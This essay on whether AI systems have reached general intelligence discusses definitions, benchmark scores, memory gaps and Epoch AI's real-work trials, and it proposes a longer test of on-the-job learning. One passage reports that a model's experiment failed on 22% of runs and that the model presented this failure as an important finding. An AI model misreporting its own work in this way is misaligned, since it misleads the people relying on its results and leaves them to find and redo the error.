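The best-known claim that general intelligence has arrived comes from a *Nature* article by four San Diego scholars, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argue mainly from the range of things AI can do. Daily Nous quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now "generally intelligent". According to Johnson, the article came out of a year of discussion among the four, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science.

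*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the article, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Only the second phrase has historically included learning without a programmer in its meaning. Evidence that a system can do many things supports the claim that it is generally intelligent in the everyday sense. Showing that it is an AGI in the 2002 sense would also require evidence of how it handles a domain that nobody prepared it for.

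Some critics object that the article treats people and language models as comparable black boxes, even though engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text. This is a weaker objection, because knowing what they trained a model to do doesn't tell engineers everything it learned, so they still have to test it.

Philosophers disagreed. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew 51 responses. In the first, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini said that they had had it for more than two years. The next commenter wrote "No, of course not", and the blog's host then asked for arguments only. The two commenters probably didn't disagree much about what the models could do. People who know the same facts but give confident, opposite answers are often using a word differently.

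Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, avoids this problem by first defining AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition keeps the condition of breadth, within limits, and drops the other two. Mollick points out that it leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He considers Fable 5.2 only "almost" an AGI by this definition, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. So even some people who judge AI by its performance, and are very impressed, don't think AGI has quite arrived.

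Performance is also harder to separate from learning over a long period. Suppose a system can do 99% of the tasks that come up in a job, and a worker gets 50 tasks a week. The chance that the system can do all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so in roughly two weeks out of five it will get at least one task it can't do. The share of familiar tasks will also fall as laws, products and colleagues change. A system that can't learn will outperform people for a while and then need its makers to retrain it. If OpenAI's charter means that a system must keep outperforming people without that help, then the charter requires learning after all.

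### Memory and real work

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models by their definition in 2025. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

The memory tasks are things people do without thinking, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday, summarising the end of a story they read the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 could explain almost any accounting standard in its training data, but it couldn't remember the one its user had just adopted. It also scored zero for adaptation. An example of an adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players are told whether each choice was right or wrong and must work out the sorting rule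 from that.

These scores no longer describe the best systems. Much of ARC-AGI-3 requires working out hidden rules from feedback, and many systems now keep records between conversations. How much such records should count is disputed. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, says models use huge text inputs or outside retrieval to "fake persistence". That seems too strict for facts, since a person who looks up an address in a notebook isn't faking anything. The objection is better for skills, since notes preserve them less well.

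Reynolds also asks whether a system that cannot retain new information can be generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a related objection to using an ordinary average, which lets excellence in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. With only two abilities, scores of 90 and 0 have the same average as 45 and 45. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is 0 for the first pair and 45 for the second. The paper's measure combines stricter and looser ways of averaging, and it lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%.

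This is a reasonable correction if people are going to quote the percentage as a distance from AGI, though GPT-5 failed by either calculation. The correction also requires someone to decide how heavily to penalise an uneven profile.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to writing short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against a list of what they would expect from one of Epoch AI's own employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

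Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is still a failure because an editor would reject or return every one of those pieces. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Someone at Epoch would have had to notice the mistake and redo the analysis, which might take about as long as doing it from the start.

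The November follow-up included two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so their 17-point gap in real work suggests that performance is not easy to observe, because the result depends on which tasks are tested.

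The failure on every task sounds worse than it is, because removing tasks from the set as models master them will always make the models look unsuccessful. Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

The trial is evidence that the best models fall short of skilled employees in at least one workplace, which matters to people who judge AI by performance. The pattern of failures is more relevant to those who care about learning. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that involve judgement or picking up patterns from examples. They gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it still produced a cluttered chart, while the staff designer made a clean, simple one.

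However, the designer had presumably spent months getting used to that style and hearing colleagues' feedback on each chart. A newly hired designer might also produce a cluttered chart on the first day. The published scores cover the models' work at only one point, so they don't show whether a model would reach the standard after 20 rounds of criticism, as a good new employee probably would.

### A result that would separate them

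Part of this dispute is about what to call a system, and no experiment can settle that. The factual part is whether wide skill comes with the ability to keep learning, which researchers could test with a longer version of Epoch's trial.

A test of new learning would need a domain that didn't exist when the system was trained, such as an invented company with its own products, legal code and technical notation. The system and a group of human newcomers would work there for six months, using the same handbook and corrected by the same supervisor. Each month's problems would depend on methods learned in earlier months. The system's makers would not be allowed to retrain it or write new code, but it could take notes or change itself in any way it had learned to.

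A second copy of the system would do the same work, but the researchers would erase its memory every week and give it only the handbook. This copy is necessary because a broadly skilled system might do well from the start using what it already knows. The difference in performance between the two copies would show how much the system had learned on the job. ARC Prize already makes a similar comparison within a single game, using two setups.

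Suppose the newcomers start at 30 out of 100 and finish at 85, while the copy that keeps its memory goes from 60 to 88 and the other copy stays at 60. Wide training would then have produced lasting learning in this domain, as supporters of the performance view predict. If this happened in several unrelated domains, both sides could call the system an AGI.

If both copies stayed at 60 for the whole six months, the system would be much less useful than any of the newcomers by the last day, despite knowing far more than they did on the first. Someone who defines AGI by performance across existing jobs could still say that the system qualified, since one strange company is a small part of the economy, but someone who requires learning would disagree. If the result were the same in other new domains, it would refute the argument that wide skill makes a separate test of learning unnecessary.

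A third possibility is that both copies score 88 from the first week. The system would then be working everything out from the handbook each time, and the invented company's work would be too easy to show whether the system can build up a skill. The researchers would have to make the work harder until even a very capable newcomer needed experience to do it.
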